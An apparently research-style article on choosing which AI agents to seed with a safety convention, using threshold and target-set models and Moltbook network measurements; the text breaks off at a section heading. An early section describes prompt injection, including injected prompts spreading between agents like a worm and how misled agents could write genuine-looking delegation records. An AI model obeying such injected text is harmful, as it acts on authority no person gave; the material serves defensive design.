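# Choosing which AI agents to seed with a safety convention: target set selection under threshold dynamics

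## Conventions, thresholds and the seeding problem

Target set selection is the mathematical problem of finding the smallest group in a network whose initial conversion to a new practice leads everyone else to adopt it. Each member starts with an old practice and switches once enough of the members it observes have switched. The idea that people join in when enough others have comes from sociology, where it helped explain riots, strikes and the spread of new farming methods. Work on marketing then raised the question of whom to convert first, and computer scientists have studied it since the early 2000s.

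The seeding problem now also applies to populations of AI agents. An AI agent here is a large language model running in a software loop, in which it plans a step, acts through tools, observes the outcome and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation in the first tier can install a safety practice in all its agents at once. Nobody can do that in the third, so a practice that works only when others share it has to spread from agent to agent.

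A convention is a shared way of acting that benefits an agent more when the agents it deals with also follow it. A safety convention is one whose general adoption lowers the risk of harm. In one hypothetical safety convention, agents attach a record of origin to every instruction they pass on and refuse any instruction that arrives without one.

This harm is real. Agents hand tasks to one another in chains, and malicious text in a web page or document can pass for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, points out that no standard lets an agent far down the chain verify that a person authorised the action it is about to take, and cites work in which injected prompts copied themselves from agent to agent like a worm. Dalugoda, who works for Helixar, also proposes a working counterpart of the invented record. A token names the person who authorised a task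 and the scope of the permission. Each agent that hands the task on adds an entry, and the signature on that entry covers all the earlier ones, so anyone who later alters or inserts an entry invalidates the chain of signatures. A recipient can check the whole history with one public key and the identifier of the current session. However, the signatures remain valid if injected text misleads a legitimate agent into writing a genuine entry with a false description. The invented convention concerns the authority that the whole chain of work carries, which *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), a comparison of several proposals of this kind, distinguishes from the identity of whoever is making the current request.

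Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

### A threshold from payoffs

Suppose an agent deals with five others, none of which attaches records. If it alone adopts the convention, it has to refuse everything they send, and nobody checks the records it attaches to its own instructions. It is safe from forged instructions only because it accepts no instructions at all, so its operator would do better to switch the convention off. Once enough of the others adopt the convention, the operator does better to keep it on, and a little algebra gives the threshold.

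Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, derive it from a simple game that they take from the economist Stephen Morris. Two linked agents each earn a if both follow the new convention, b if both keep to the old practice, and 0 if they differ. An agent must act the same way towards all its neighbours, meaning the agents it observes, and its payoff is the sum over all of them. Let it have d neighbours, a fraction p of which have adopted. Following the convention then earns it pda, and keeping to the old practice earns it (1 − p)db. The convention is at least as good when pda ≥ (1 − p)db. The number d cancels, which leaves

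p ≥ b/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold, the fraction of its neighbours that must have adopted before it adopts. We assume work done under the origin-record convention is worth more because fewer forged instructions get through, so let a = 3 and b = 2. The threshold is then 2/5. For an agent with five neighbours, the calculation is as follows.

| Adopting neighbours | Payoff from the convention | Payoff from the old practice |
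|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |

The payoffs tie at two adopters. Easley and Kleinberg break ties in favour of the new behaviour, so the agent switches at two rather than waiting for a third. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, uses the same rule and notes that it affects his results only when the numbers coincide exactly. But this can easily happen with round payoffs and few neighbours.

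Setting the payoff for a mismatch to zero is a simplification, and it is slightly inaccurate for this convention. An adopter refuses what a non-adopter sends, but the non-adopter can still carry out the adopter's instructions and ignore the record. Morris gives the threshold for arbitrary payoffs as a/(a + b), where a is what an agent loses by adopting when its neighbour has not, and b is what it loses by not adopting when its neighbour has. Suppose the one-way traffic between an adopter and a non-adopter is worth 1. If the adopter gets that value, the threshold is (2 − 1)/((2 − 1) + (3 − 0)) = 1/4. If the non-adopter gets it, the threshold is (2 − 0)/((2 − 0) + (3 − 1)) = 1/2, and an agent with five neighbours needs three adopters among them. So a convention is harder to spread when agents that ignore it still get some of its benefits, even though everyone gains by sharing it.

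None of this requires an agent to calculate payoffs. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the point where the perceived benefits of joining in exceed the perceived costs, and notes that two people may have the same threshold for different reasons. An agent might also copy its neighbours because it treats their behaviour as evidence of what works. The theory assumes only that each agent has a threshold, whatever the reason for it, and we would have to measure whether language-model agents do.

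### The linear threshold model

An agent may respond more to the orchestrator that assigns its tasks than to a peer it meets once a week. The linear threshold model, as defined in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015), allows for this. It uses the influence graph, which has an arrow from agent u to agent v if v observes u's behaviour and may respond to it. Each arrow has a weight w(u,v) between 0 and 1, and each agent v has a threshold θ(v) between 0 and 1. Agent v adopts as soon as the weights of its adopting neighbours sum to at least θ(v). For example, if v has a threshold of 0.5 and gives its orchestrator weight 0.5 and two peers 0.25 each, it adopts once either the orchestrator or both peers have adopted. Setting each weight w(u,v) to one over the number of v's neighbours gives the simple fraction rule.

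In much of the literature on target sets, thresholds are whole numbers. *Discovering Small Target Sets in Social Networks* (Cordasco, Mecchia and colleagues, 2016) gives each agent v a count t(v), and v adopts once at least t(v) of its neighbours have. A fractional threshold can be converted to a count by multiplying it by the agent's degree (its number of neighbours) and rounding up. At a threshold of 2/5, an agent with three or five neighbours needs two adopters, and an agent with six needs three.

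Certain agents, the seeds, follow the convention from the start, whatever their neighbours do. Everyone else begins with the old practice. In each round, each remaining agent adopts the convention if the current adopters meet its threshold, and the cascade ends when a round adds no new adopters. A target set is a set of seeds from which the convention reaches every agent. The rounds mostly just simplify the description, because Kempe and colleagues prove that delaying any agent's adoption by any finite time leaves the final set of adopters unchanged. This result makes the model easier to apply to software agents, which do not act in step.

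In a cascade small enough to trace by hand, one firm operates agents A1, A2 and A3, and another operates B1, B2 and B3. Each agent observes the other two agents in its firm and the agent with the same number in the other firm. Each agent therefore has three neighbours and, at a threshold of 2/5, needs two of them to adopt the convention before it does.

If A1 and B2 are the seeds, A2 has two adopting neighbours in the first round, its colleague A1 and its counterpart B2, so it adopts. B1 also adopts, because it observes A1 and B2. A3 and B3 have only one adopting neighbour each and do not adopt. In the second round A3 observes A1 and A2, B3 observes B1 and B2, and both adopt, which brings the number of converted agents to four. Easley and Kleinberg work through a six-node example that has the same payoffs and unfolds in the same way.

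Seeding A1 and its counterpart B1 instead gives every other agent exactly one adopting neighbour, so no other agent adopts. If A1 and A2 are the seeds, A3 adopts, but each agent in the other firm has at most one adopting neighbour, so the convention does not spread there. Six of the fifteen possible pairs convert the whole network, namely those that combine agents from different firms who are not counterparts. Since all the agents in the network have the same degree and threshold, no ranking of individual agents would have identified these pairs.

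### One threshold out of a hundred

In the six-agent network, the outcome depends on where the seeds are. Granovetter showed that an outcome can depend just as sharply on the thresholds, even when position doesn't matter. He imagined 100 people in a square who can all see each other. One will riot unprompted (threshold 0), one needs to see one rioter (threshold 1), one needs to see two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first person starts rioting, the second joins, then the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

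Then Granovetter replaced the person with threshold 1 by one with threshold 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody now has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has moved from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter observed that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

When everyone observes everyone, as in this crowd, one function describes the process. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share r(t) has joined by round t, the share in the next round is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process settles where F(r) = r. The second crowd settles almost at once because F is flat just above the starting point.

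Even an accurate survey of average willingness would not help someone trying to spread a convention tell the two crowds apart. But they could start the cascade in the crowd that stalled by converting any one of its 99 onlookers. That would make two rioters, which satisfies both people with threshold 2, and the rest would follow in order. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the collective result less sensitive to such small changes in thresholds, since someone may join by chance before their threshold is met. Language models produce variable output by design, so their collective result may also be less sensitive than that of Granovetter's ideal crowd, to a degree that depends on how variable their adoption decisions are.

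### Three versions of the task

The seeding problem comes in three forms, which differ in what is fixed and in who picks the seeds.

In one form of the problem, the seeder may choose any agents and must find the smallest target set that produces full adoption. Chen studied this form for arbitrary given thresholds. For the six agents, the smallest set has two seeds, because an agent that needs two adopting neighbours will never adopt in response to a single seed.

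In another form of the problem, the number of seeds is fixed at k, and the task is to find the k agents that produce the widest spread. The question goes back to the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson, who asked which customers a firm should give free samples to. Kempe and colleagues made it precise by defining the influence of a seed set, the quantity to be maximised, as the expected number of adopters once the cascade has ended. They also allow agents to be weighted differently, so a seeder might give more weight to agents that can move money or change production code than to agents that summarise documents. Among the six agents, the best single seed yields one adopter (itself) and the best pair yields six.

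In the last form of the problem, a random fraction of the population follows the convention and never gives it up. The critical mass is the smallest such fraction that overturns the established practice. Researchers who run experiments with groups of people or agents usually measure this quantity, and it is the relevant one for a seeder who can convert agents but cannot see the network. Two random seeds among the six agents convert everyone with probability 6/15, or 40 percent. Three do so with probability 90 percent, failing only in the two cases where all three are in the same firm. Random seeding needs four seeds to be certain of converting everyone, twice as many as the smallest target set contains.

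A figure for one form of the problem is a poor guide to another. Even if a quarter of a population must be committed when seeds are chosen at random, far fewer might be enough when they are chosen carefully.

### What stops a cascade

When A1 and A2 were the seeds, the other firm did not adopt the convention. Each of its agents had two of its three neighbours inside the firm, so it could see at most one adopter. Morris identified such cohesion as the general obstacle. He calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a fraction p of its neighbours inside the group. When agents switch at a fraction q, a group without seeds blocks the convention if every member has more than a fraction 1 − q of its neighbours inside. With q = 2/5, the fraction inside must exceed 3/5, so either firm, being 2/3-cohesive, blocks the convention if it has no seeds.

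Easley and Kleinberg give a short proof that blocking groups always stop a cascade and that nothing else does. Suppose a blocking group contains no seed. The first member to adopt could have adopting neighbours only outside the group, and these make up less than a fraction q of its neighbours, so no member ever adopts. Conversely, suppose a cascade has ended with some agents unconverted. Each of them has less than a fraction q of adopting neighbours, or it would have switched. The rest of its neighbours, more than 1 − q of the total, are also unconverted, so the unconverted agents together form a blocking group.

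The argument still holds when thresholds differ, as long as each member has enough neighbours inside the group for its own threshold. *Generalized degeneracy, dynamic monopolies and maximum degenerate subgraphs* (2012) states that, when thresholds are numbers of neighbours, seeds reach the entire network exactly when the unseeded agents contain no group in which every member has fewer neighbours outside the group than its threshold. The proof uses only the agents that each member observes, so the result also holds when one agent observes another without being observed back.

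A target set is therefore a set of seeds with at least one member in every blocking group. In the six-agent network, each firm is a blocking group, and so is each square formed by two agents of one firm and their counterparts in the other. A1 and B2 form a target set because each firm and each of the three squares contains at least one of them. If the seeds are A1 and B1, the cascade fails in the square of A2, A3, B2 and B3, which contains neither of them.

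In Easley and Kleinberg's example of a stalled cascade, a network has 17 nodes and a threshold of 2/5. Two seeds convert five other nodes before the spread stops at two groups of cohesion 2/3. In one of these groups, which has seven members, converting either of two particular members restarts the cascade and converts all seven, while converting either of two others changes nobody else. A seeder can also improve the convention instead of changing the seeds. Raising the payoff a from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold from 2/5 to 1/3, and the original two seeds then convert the entire network. In the origin-record example, easier checking or better protection against forged instructions might spread the convention as much as several extra seeds would.

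Blocking groups also explain why seeds scattered at random may spread a convention further than a concentrated group can. Morris considers an infinite square grid on which each agent has four neighbours. A finite group of initial adopters can take over the grid only if one adopting neighbour in four is enough to convert an agent, because there is always a half of the grid with no initial adopters, and even the agents along its edge have three of their four neighbours inside it. Morris takes a later result by Lee and Valentinyi to suggest that if the initial adopters are instead scattered at random, the convention spreads for any threshold below one half, even if they are an arbitrarily small share of the population. The half-grid then contains adopters, and no finite group is cohesive enough to hold out. Whether scattered or concentrated seeds do better therefore depends on what kind of blocking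 groups a network contains.

### Why finding seeds is harder than checking them

A computer can check a proposed seed set almost instantly, even in a large network, by running the cascade and seeing whether it reaches every agent. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. One hundred agents contain about 17 trillion sets of ten. A computer that tested a million sets a second would need about 200 days to go through them, and about 17 million years to go through the sets of twenty.

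Some methods are faster than trying every possible set of seeds, but theory limits what they can achieve. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, a class that includes many scheduling, routing and packing problems. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. Finding the smallest target set and finding the k seeds that produce the widest spread are both NP-hard. If most researchers are right, no method for either problem is fast and exact on every network, though one may still be fast and exact on the particular network at hand.

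A seeder may also accept an approximate answer. An algorithm's approximation factor limits how far its result can be from the best one on any input. If the smallest target set has 10 agents, an algorithm with factor 2 returns at most 20. For the widest spread, the guarantee is a share of the best possible result, and Kempe and colleagues guarantee about 63 percent when thresholds are drawn at random. The smallest target set is much harder to approximate. Chen proved that even a factor as generous as a power of the logarithm of the network's size is hard to attain.

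### What the theory takes for granted

All of these results rest on assumptions that seem mild for pen-and-paper networks and become empirical claims once the network consists of AI agents.

The first is that the seeder knows the influence graph. Small errors in the graph can make the seeding fail completely. Suppose the seeder has the links between the two firms slightly wrong, and A1's real counterpart is B2 while A2's is B1. The recommended seeds, A1 and B2, are then counterparts, and they convert no other agents.

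Another assumption is that each agent has a fixed threshold and always adopts when its adopting neighbours reach that number. If an agent with two adopting neighbours out of five adopts only sometimes, a single threshold is the wrong description, and a curve of adoption probabilities has to replace it.

The models also require a monotone response, meaning that an additional adopter among an agent's neighbours never makes that agent less inclined to adopt. The payoffs of the coordination game guarantee this, but a safety convention could violate it because protection is partly a public good. An agent gains less from screening out forged instructions when all its neighbours already do so, and its operator might then drop the checks.

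Finally, adopters never go back. This needs no separate assumption, because it follows from the monotone response and from seeds that hold firm. Easley and Kleinberg explain that once an agent has switched, the number of its adopting neighbours can only grow, so its reason for switching only gets stronger. But if the seeds respond to their neighbours like everyone else, adopters can go back. Morris gives the example of agents in a line, each observing the one on either side, where every second agent starts with the new convention. Every adopter then has two neighbours with the old practice, and every non-adopter has two with the new one. If they all respond at the same moment, they all switch, which reverses the pattern, so they keep switching for ever.

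## Mapping which agents observe which

The theory assumes the influence graph is known, but a seeder has to build it from logs. Before drawing any arrows, the seeder should mark which agents share an operator, because the operator can update those agents together instead of waiting for the convention to spread among them.

### Agents that share an operator

Two agents that run on the same model with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task) are in effect two copies of one program. Whoever maintains the prompt can add the rule about origin records, and every copy will have it from its next session.

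Such an update can even reach agents with thousands of different owners. On Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people set them up and watch. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an agent joins by installing a file that tells it to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. They compared archived versions of the platform's instruction files with 1.3 million posts from its first 40 days. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. General advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect, but upvotes on comments rose by about 11 percent when upvoting became a step in the checklist. These comparisons have no control group, and only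 four days of data follow the March change, so other events on the volatile platform may explain part of the fall.

Anyone who wants Moltbook's agents to check for origin records should therefore first ask whoever edits the checklist. That is presumably Meta, which bought the platform in March 2026, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Meta also hopes to connect billions of its own Muse agents so that they can work together, according to *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). If Meta keeps control of those agents' standing instructions, it will be able to install a convention in all of them without seeding.

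Owners can change their agents too. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the human-written files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week to see how much such files matter. Five of the agents used the same model and differed only in their personality file, yet their average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words. So agents that share a model may behave differently, and a seeder should group them by who can edit their instructions.

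The unit to seed may then be the operator rather than the agent. In the network of six agents from two firms, the smallest target sets, such as {A1, B2}, contain one agent from each firm. The seeder therefore needs the consent of both firms, but a firm that agrees to convert one agent can convert all three of its agents with the same update, so no cascade is needed. Seeding is useful when there are many operators and the seeder can persuade only a few of them. In that case it makes sense to measure a seed set by the number of operators the seeder must persuade.

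Identifying the operators can be difficult. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a security company's account of an exposed database, counts 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Yet Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and all but eight had a single agent. The two counts cover different populations, since Wiz counted every registration at a time when a simple loop could create agents without limit, whereas the later study used profiles that a crawler collected. One person can also hold several X accounts.

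Timing sometimes reveals that accounts share an operator. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found four accounts that had written about a third of the comments in an early sample, nearly all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator but concedes that there could be several, because the four accounts' comments varied more in content than those of other accounts.

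### What counts as an edge

The best evidence that agent v observes agent u, drawn as an arrow from u to v, is a log of the texts that v loaded into its context, the material a model works from when it produces its next output. A reply from v to u is weaker evidence, though v must normally have received u's message to answer it. If agents share a memory, the arrow runs from the agent that wrote an entry to the agent that retrieved it.

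When agent u delegates a task to agent v, the map gets an arrow in each direction, because v sees u's instruction and u later sees v's result. Agent v learns from the instruction whether u attaches records of origin, and u learns from the result whether v refuses instructions without them.

Network studies usually draw an arrow from the agent that writes a reply to the agent that receives it, to trace attention. Influence runs the other way, so anyone who uses this data to choose seeds has to reverse every arrow. Otherwise the seeds will be agents that observe many others, rather than agents with many observers.

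A map can also easily include far too many links. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) maps the same twelve days on Moltbook in two ways. The first map links any two agents that posted in the same community. Its 10,191 agents have about 32 million links, roughly 60 percent of all possible pairs, mainly because so many agents posted in one community, "general". The second map links each commenter to the author of the post, which connects only about 0.1 percent of possible pairs. Moltbook looks like Granovetter's crowd on the first map, where an agent's position makes no difference, but position matters a great deal on the second. Posting in the same community is weak evidence that one agent has read another, so the second map is the better starting point.

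The weight of an edge depends on what limits communication. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two assumptions about how false claims spread between agents. Let q be the chance that an exposed agent takes up the claim, and let every agent have k links. If each link carries a fixed amount of exposure τ, an early spreader produces qτk new spreaders on average, so the claim spreads faster when agents have more links. If each sender divides a fixed total exposure b among its links, the average is qb, however many links it has. The paper also reports an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3 in a ring, a denser network and a complete network, where each copy had two, four and five neighbours respectively. The first copy to hold a false claim passed it to 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others on average, a third of its neighbours in each case.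 Each link carried the full message in this experiment, as in the first assumption.

The receiver's attention is the limit that matters in a threshold model. A natural weight w(u,v) is the share of what agent v read in a given period that agent u wrote, perhaps with extra weight for messages from an orchestrator.

The right length for that period depends on how long an observation stays in v's context or memory, which may be one session or many months. A window that is too short misses rare contacts, and one that is too long includes agents that have left. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of Moltbook agents with at least five actions had fallen silent before the last two days of their 40-day window. In Price and colleagues' comment network, 14,067 agents appear over twelve days, but only about 3,700 appear on a typical day in the second week. A seeder who relied on the cumulative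 map could easily choose agents that are no longer active.

### Common shapes

In a team with a coordinator, the workers often observe only the coordinator, so seeding the coordinator converts them all. If the seeder cannot reach the coordinator, but the coordinator observes the workers' results and weighs them equally, seeding two-fifths of the workers is enough at a threshold of 2/5. Those workers convert the coordinator, which then converts the rest.

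A hierarchy behaves like this only if agents give enough weight to their superiors. Suppose each manager has three subordinates and gives equal weight to them and to its own superior. A seed at the top then has a weight of only 0.25 for each manager directly below it, which is less than the threshold of 0.4, so the cascade stops at once. If managers give their superior a weight of at least 0.4, the same seed converts the entire hierarchy.

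In a pipeline, each agent observes the one before it. The first agent observes nobody, so it adopts only if it is seeded. Once it adopts, the rest follow in order. In a broadcast channel with one publisher, the publisher is like a coordinator that observes no other agent. If all members write to the channel and read all of it, each observes all the others, as in Granovetter's crowd.

On an open platform, a feed determines what each agent sees, and the edges change from hour to hour. The large measurements come from such platforms, where outsiders can collect the data. The seed counts above for the other network shapes are calculated from the model. An operator would have to check its own logs to see whether workers observe only their coordinator.

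### What the Moltbook studies found

For *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) downloaded every post they could reach on 2 February and drew an edge for each pair in which one agent had replied to the other. Their network has 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed edges, and the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days in more detail. The table compares these two studies with three others. Reciprocity is the share of directed edges that are matched by an edge in the opposite direction.

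| Study | Period in 2026 | What makes an edge | Agents | Directed edges | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | Reply to a post or comment | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | To 2 February | Reply to a post or comment | 17,417 | 161,320 | Low, no figure |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Comment on a post | 14,067 | About 109,000 | 1.0% |
| Li | 14 days to 10 February | Comment on a post | 22,620 | 68,207 | 1.1% |
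| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Interaction between two agents | No figure | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |

Holtz's figure is probably high partly because of the definition of an edge. Agents answer those who comment on their posts by replying to the comments, and Price and colleagues could not see these replies. All the figures are low by human standards. Holtz cites reciprocity of 30 to 70 percent on some human networks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22 percent on Twitter.

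In the network Holtz studied, agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median was one. In a threshold model, the typical agent therefore has a single neighbour and adopts as soon as that neighbour does, whatever its fractional threshold. With a threshold of 2/5, an agent that replied to 100 others would adopt only after 40 of them had. The number of agents replying to a given agent also averages 11.7, because every edge has two ends, but its median is six.

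Moltbook therefore has two kinds of hub, agents that comment on many others and agents that many others comment on. Price and colleagues found one agent that had commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no agent had received comments from more than 423. They also ranked agents by commenting activity and by attention received, weighting both scores by the standing of the agents at the other end of each link. The two top-twenty lists had no names in common. A seeder who ranked agents by total links would pick mostly prolific commenters, whom few others observe.

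Hubs also tend not to be linked to one another and deal mainly with agents that have few links. Holtz measured Moltbook's degree assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links at the two ends of an edge, at -0.210, whereas it is often weakly positive in human social networks. Converting one hub may therefore do little to convert the next, at least directly.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in later data. It followed 183,565 Moltbook agents up to 31 July and compared them with Reddit users over a period of the same length in 2008, just after Reddit had let users create communities. Among sets of three linked accounts, Moltbook had more cases in which one account commented on two others without either commenting back, while Reddit had more mutual exchange. This is the fairest comparison with people because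 both platforms were young, though the periods compared are 18 years apart.

In other respects agents resemble people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active Moltbook agents and found that activity is very unequal and attention fades over time, as in human communities. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) followed 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai for a year and found that similar agents tend to connect and that connected agents influence each other, much as people do. The tendency of similar agents to connect makes influence harder for a seeder to identify, because two similar agents may adopt a convention at the same time without either having influenced the other.

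### Why the clustering figures seem to conflict

Holtz reports a global clustering of 0.043 and a mean local clustering of 0.470 for the same network. Both measure how often two agents linked to a third are linked to each other. The global figure pools all such pairs in the network. The mean local figure calculates the share of linked pairs around each agent, then averages those shares, so an agent with two links counts as much as one with a thousand.

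Suppose 100 agents form 50 linked pairs, and all of them are also linked to one hub. Each of the 100 has two neighbours, its partner and the hub, which are linked to each other, so its local clustering is 1. The hub has 4,950 pairs of neighbours, of which only 50 are linked, so its local clustering is about 0.01. The mean local clustering is therefore 0.99. Global clustering pools the pairs of neighbours around every agent, and only 150 of those 5,050 pairs are linked, which gives 0.03. Moltbook's few very large hubs lower its global clustering in the same way.

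Two of Hou and Ji's results seem to contradict each other. They report more clustering in Moltbook than in nearly all the human networks they compared, and more than in randomly rewired versions of Moltbook that keep each agent's number of links. But they also report that connected groups of three agents, including triangles, are rarer than in the rewired versions. This is partly arithmetic, because a triangle contains three pairs of adjoining links and any other connected group of three contains only one. If the number of such pairs is roughly fixed, more triangles mean fewer connected groups. But that can't explain why triangles are also rarer. A more likely reason is that the two results come from different graphs. Hou and Ji measured clustering on the full network, ignoring the direction of links, but counted groups of three in a random sample of 5,000 agents, which keeps only about 8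 percent of the links and may miss important hubs. It is also unclear which kind of clustering is high, because they call their figure an average but define it by the global formula.

These figures also depend on how an edge is defined. *MoltGraph* (2026) builds three other kinds of graph from 30 days of Moltbook data and reports mean local figures of 0.61 to 0.75 and global figures of 0.39 to 0.49.

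The difference matters to a seeder because an agent that needs two adopting neighbours often gets them through a triangle. Where the global figure is low, most agents around a hub have no links to each other, so converting the hub gives each of them only one adopting neighbour.

### Replies are a poor record of reading

A map made from replies almost certainly misses much of what agents observe on Moltbook, because the site's checklist has them look at the feed on each visit. Of the 183,565 agents that Di Ciocco and colleagues followed, about 138,000 never wrote a comment. A reply map would show these agents observing nobody, so every one of them would have to be a seed to adopt the convention. Li found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between two agents were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8 percent came through mentions. What an agent observes therefore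 depends mostly on what the feed shows it, and it may reply to very little of that.

An account may also comment on a post without taking it in, so a reply can be misleading evidence that the account observed the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments shared only about 3 percent of their vocabulary with the posts they answered, and a classifier detected no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of cases. The classifier was trained on human debates and may misjudge agents, but the vocabulary figure does not depend on the classifier.

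*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulated runs in which one or two agents tried to persuade the rest of a small network. The simulator recorded the author, receiver and delivery path of every item an agent saw, and measured each agent's stance after every round. A better log would contain the same information. When two persuaders competed, direct exposure to one of them predicted a change of stance in the next round, and posts relayed by other agents had a smaller effect. The agents rarely mentioned these changes in their posts, so a map based on the posts alone would have missed much of the influence. A convention about origin records is easier to track than an opinion, because an agent either refuses an instruction that has no origin record or carries it out.

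An outsider without reading logs can still estimate exposure. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a study of a human platform, models what users see separately from what they respond to. In its model, an author's share of what a user sees depends on the author's number of posts raised to a power γ. At γ = 1, an author with ten times as many posts as another gets ten times the exposure, and at γ = 2 a hundred times. A seeder could estimate γ for an agent platform from a sample of feeds and use the resulting shares as edge weights.

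### How far people directed the agents

If a person writes an agent's posts or tells it when to post, the arrows into that agent may mean little, since the person decides how it responds. Li tried to detect this by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their mean. Agents on a fixed schedule should score low, and agents that people prompt at irregular times should score high. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1.0).

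A security breach provided a test because it took the platform offline for 44 hours and every agent then needed new credentials, which favoured agents whose owners were paying attention. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

Still, irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in March. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but they acted in bursts too fast for any person, and the busiest had a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The platform also changed its schedule during Li's fourteen days, moving on 5 February from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted on time at every check for five days before and five days after the change would score 1.24, and Li's method would class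 it as human-influenced. The 54.8 percent is therefore probably too high, though timing alone can't show by how much.

### Signs of a wrong map

If the map is correct, an agent with a positive threshold adopts only after at least one of its neighbours has, unless it is a seed. So when other agents adopt before any of their neighbours on the map, either the map lacks an edge or something other than their neighbours changed them. Timing helps distinguish these cases. If unrelated agents all switch within half an hour, the seeder should look for an edited checklist or another central update. If they switch one at a time, they may have read a common source that the map leaves out. An occasional isolated case may be chance.

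A subtler sign of an error in the map is an agent that adopts with too few adopting neighbours. In the earlier mistake about the six agents, A1's real counterpart is B2 and A2's is B1. If the seeds are A1 and B1, nobody else should adopt according to the map. But A2 and B2 both adopt in the first round, although each needs two adopting neighbours and has only one on the map. The seeder then knows to check the links of A2 and B2.

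The opposite error, mapping an edge that doesn't exist, is harder to spot. If an agent hasn't adopted the convention although most of its mapped neighbours have, it may never have read their messages, or it may have a high threshold. Niu and colleagues follow one specified claim through the message logs and record separately which agents receive it and which use it. To separate the two explanations, a seeder can do the same with an innocuous phrase before seeding the convention. An agent that never receives the phrase from a supposed neighbour probably doesn't observe that neighbour, but one that receives it and doesn't use it may still be an observer that is slow to respond.

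## Measuring how an agent responds to its neighbours

Once the map shows whom an agent observes, the seeder needs to know how many of those neighbours must adopt the convention before the agent does. This number is hard to measure in people, because nobody can put the same person in the same situation hundreds of times. A researcher can describe the situation to a language model in a prompt and repeat the query as often as needed.

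### From a threshold to a curve

An adoption curve gives the probability f(m,k) that an agent adopts when m of its k neighbours have. To estimate it, the seeder varies m and k while keeping the rest of the agent's context fixed, including its standing instructions, its task and the wording that describes its neighbours. For each pair (m,k), the seeder runs the agent many times in fresh sessions and records the fraction of runs in which it adopts. An agent with a true threshold would never adopt below it and always adopt at or above it.

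For the origin-record convention, the seeder could give the agent an instruction that has no origin record, show it that two of its five neighbours refuse such instructions, and count how often it refuses too. Asking the agent whether it would refuse is a weaker test, because its answer may differ from its behaviour.

With n queries, the standard error of the estimate is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is at most 0.035 for 200 queries and 0.01 for 2,500. In the network of six agents, where everyone has three neighbours, running 200 queries for each value of m from 0 to 3 takes only 800 queries. If the model's weights are public, the seeder can avoid sampling by reading the scores the model assigns to its two possible answers. If "adopt" scores A and "decline" scores D, the probability of adopting is 1/(1 + e^(D − A)).

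### Ten peers and a weather forecast

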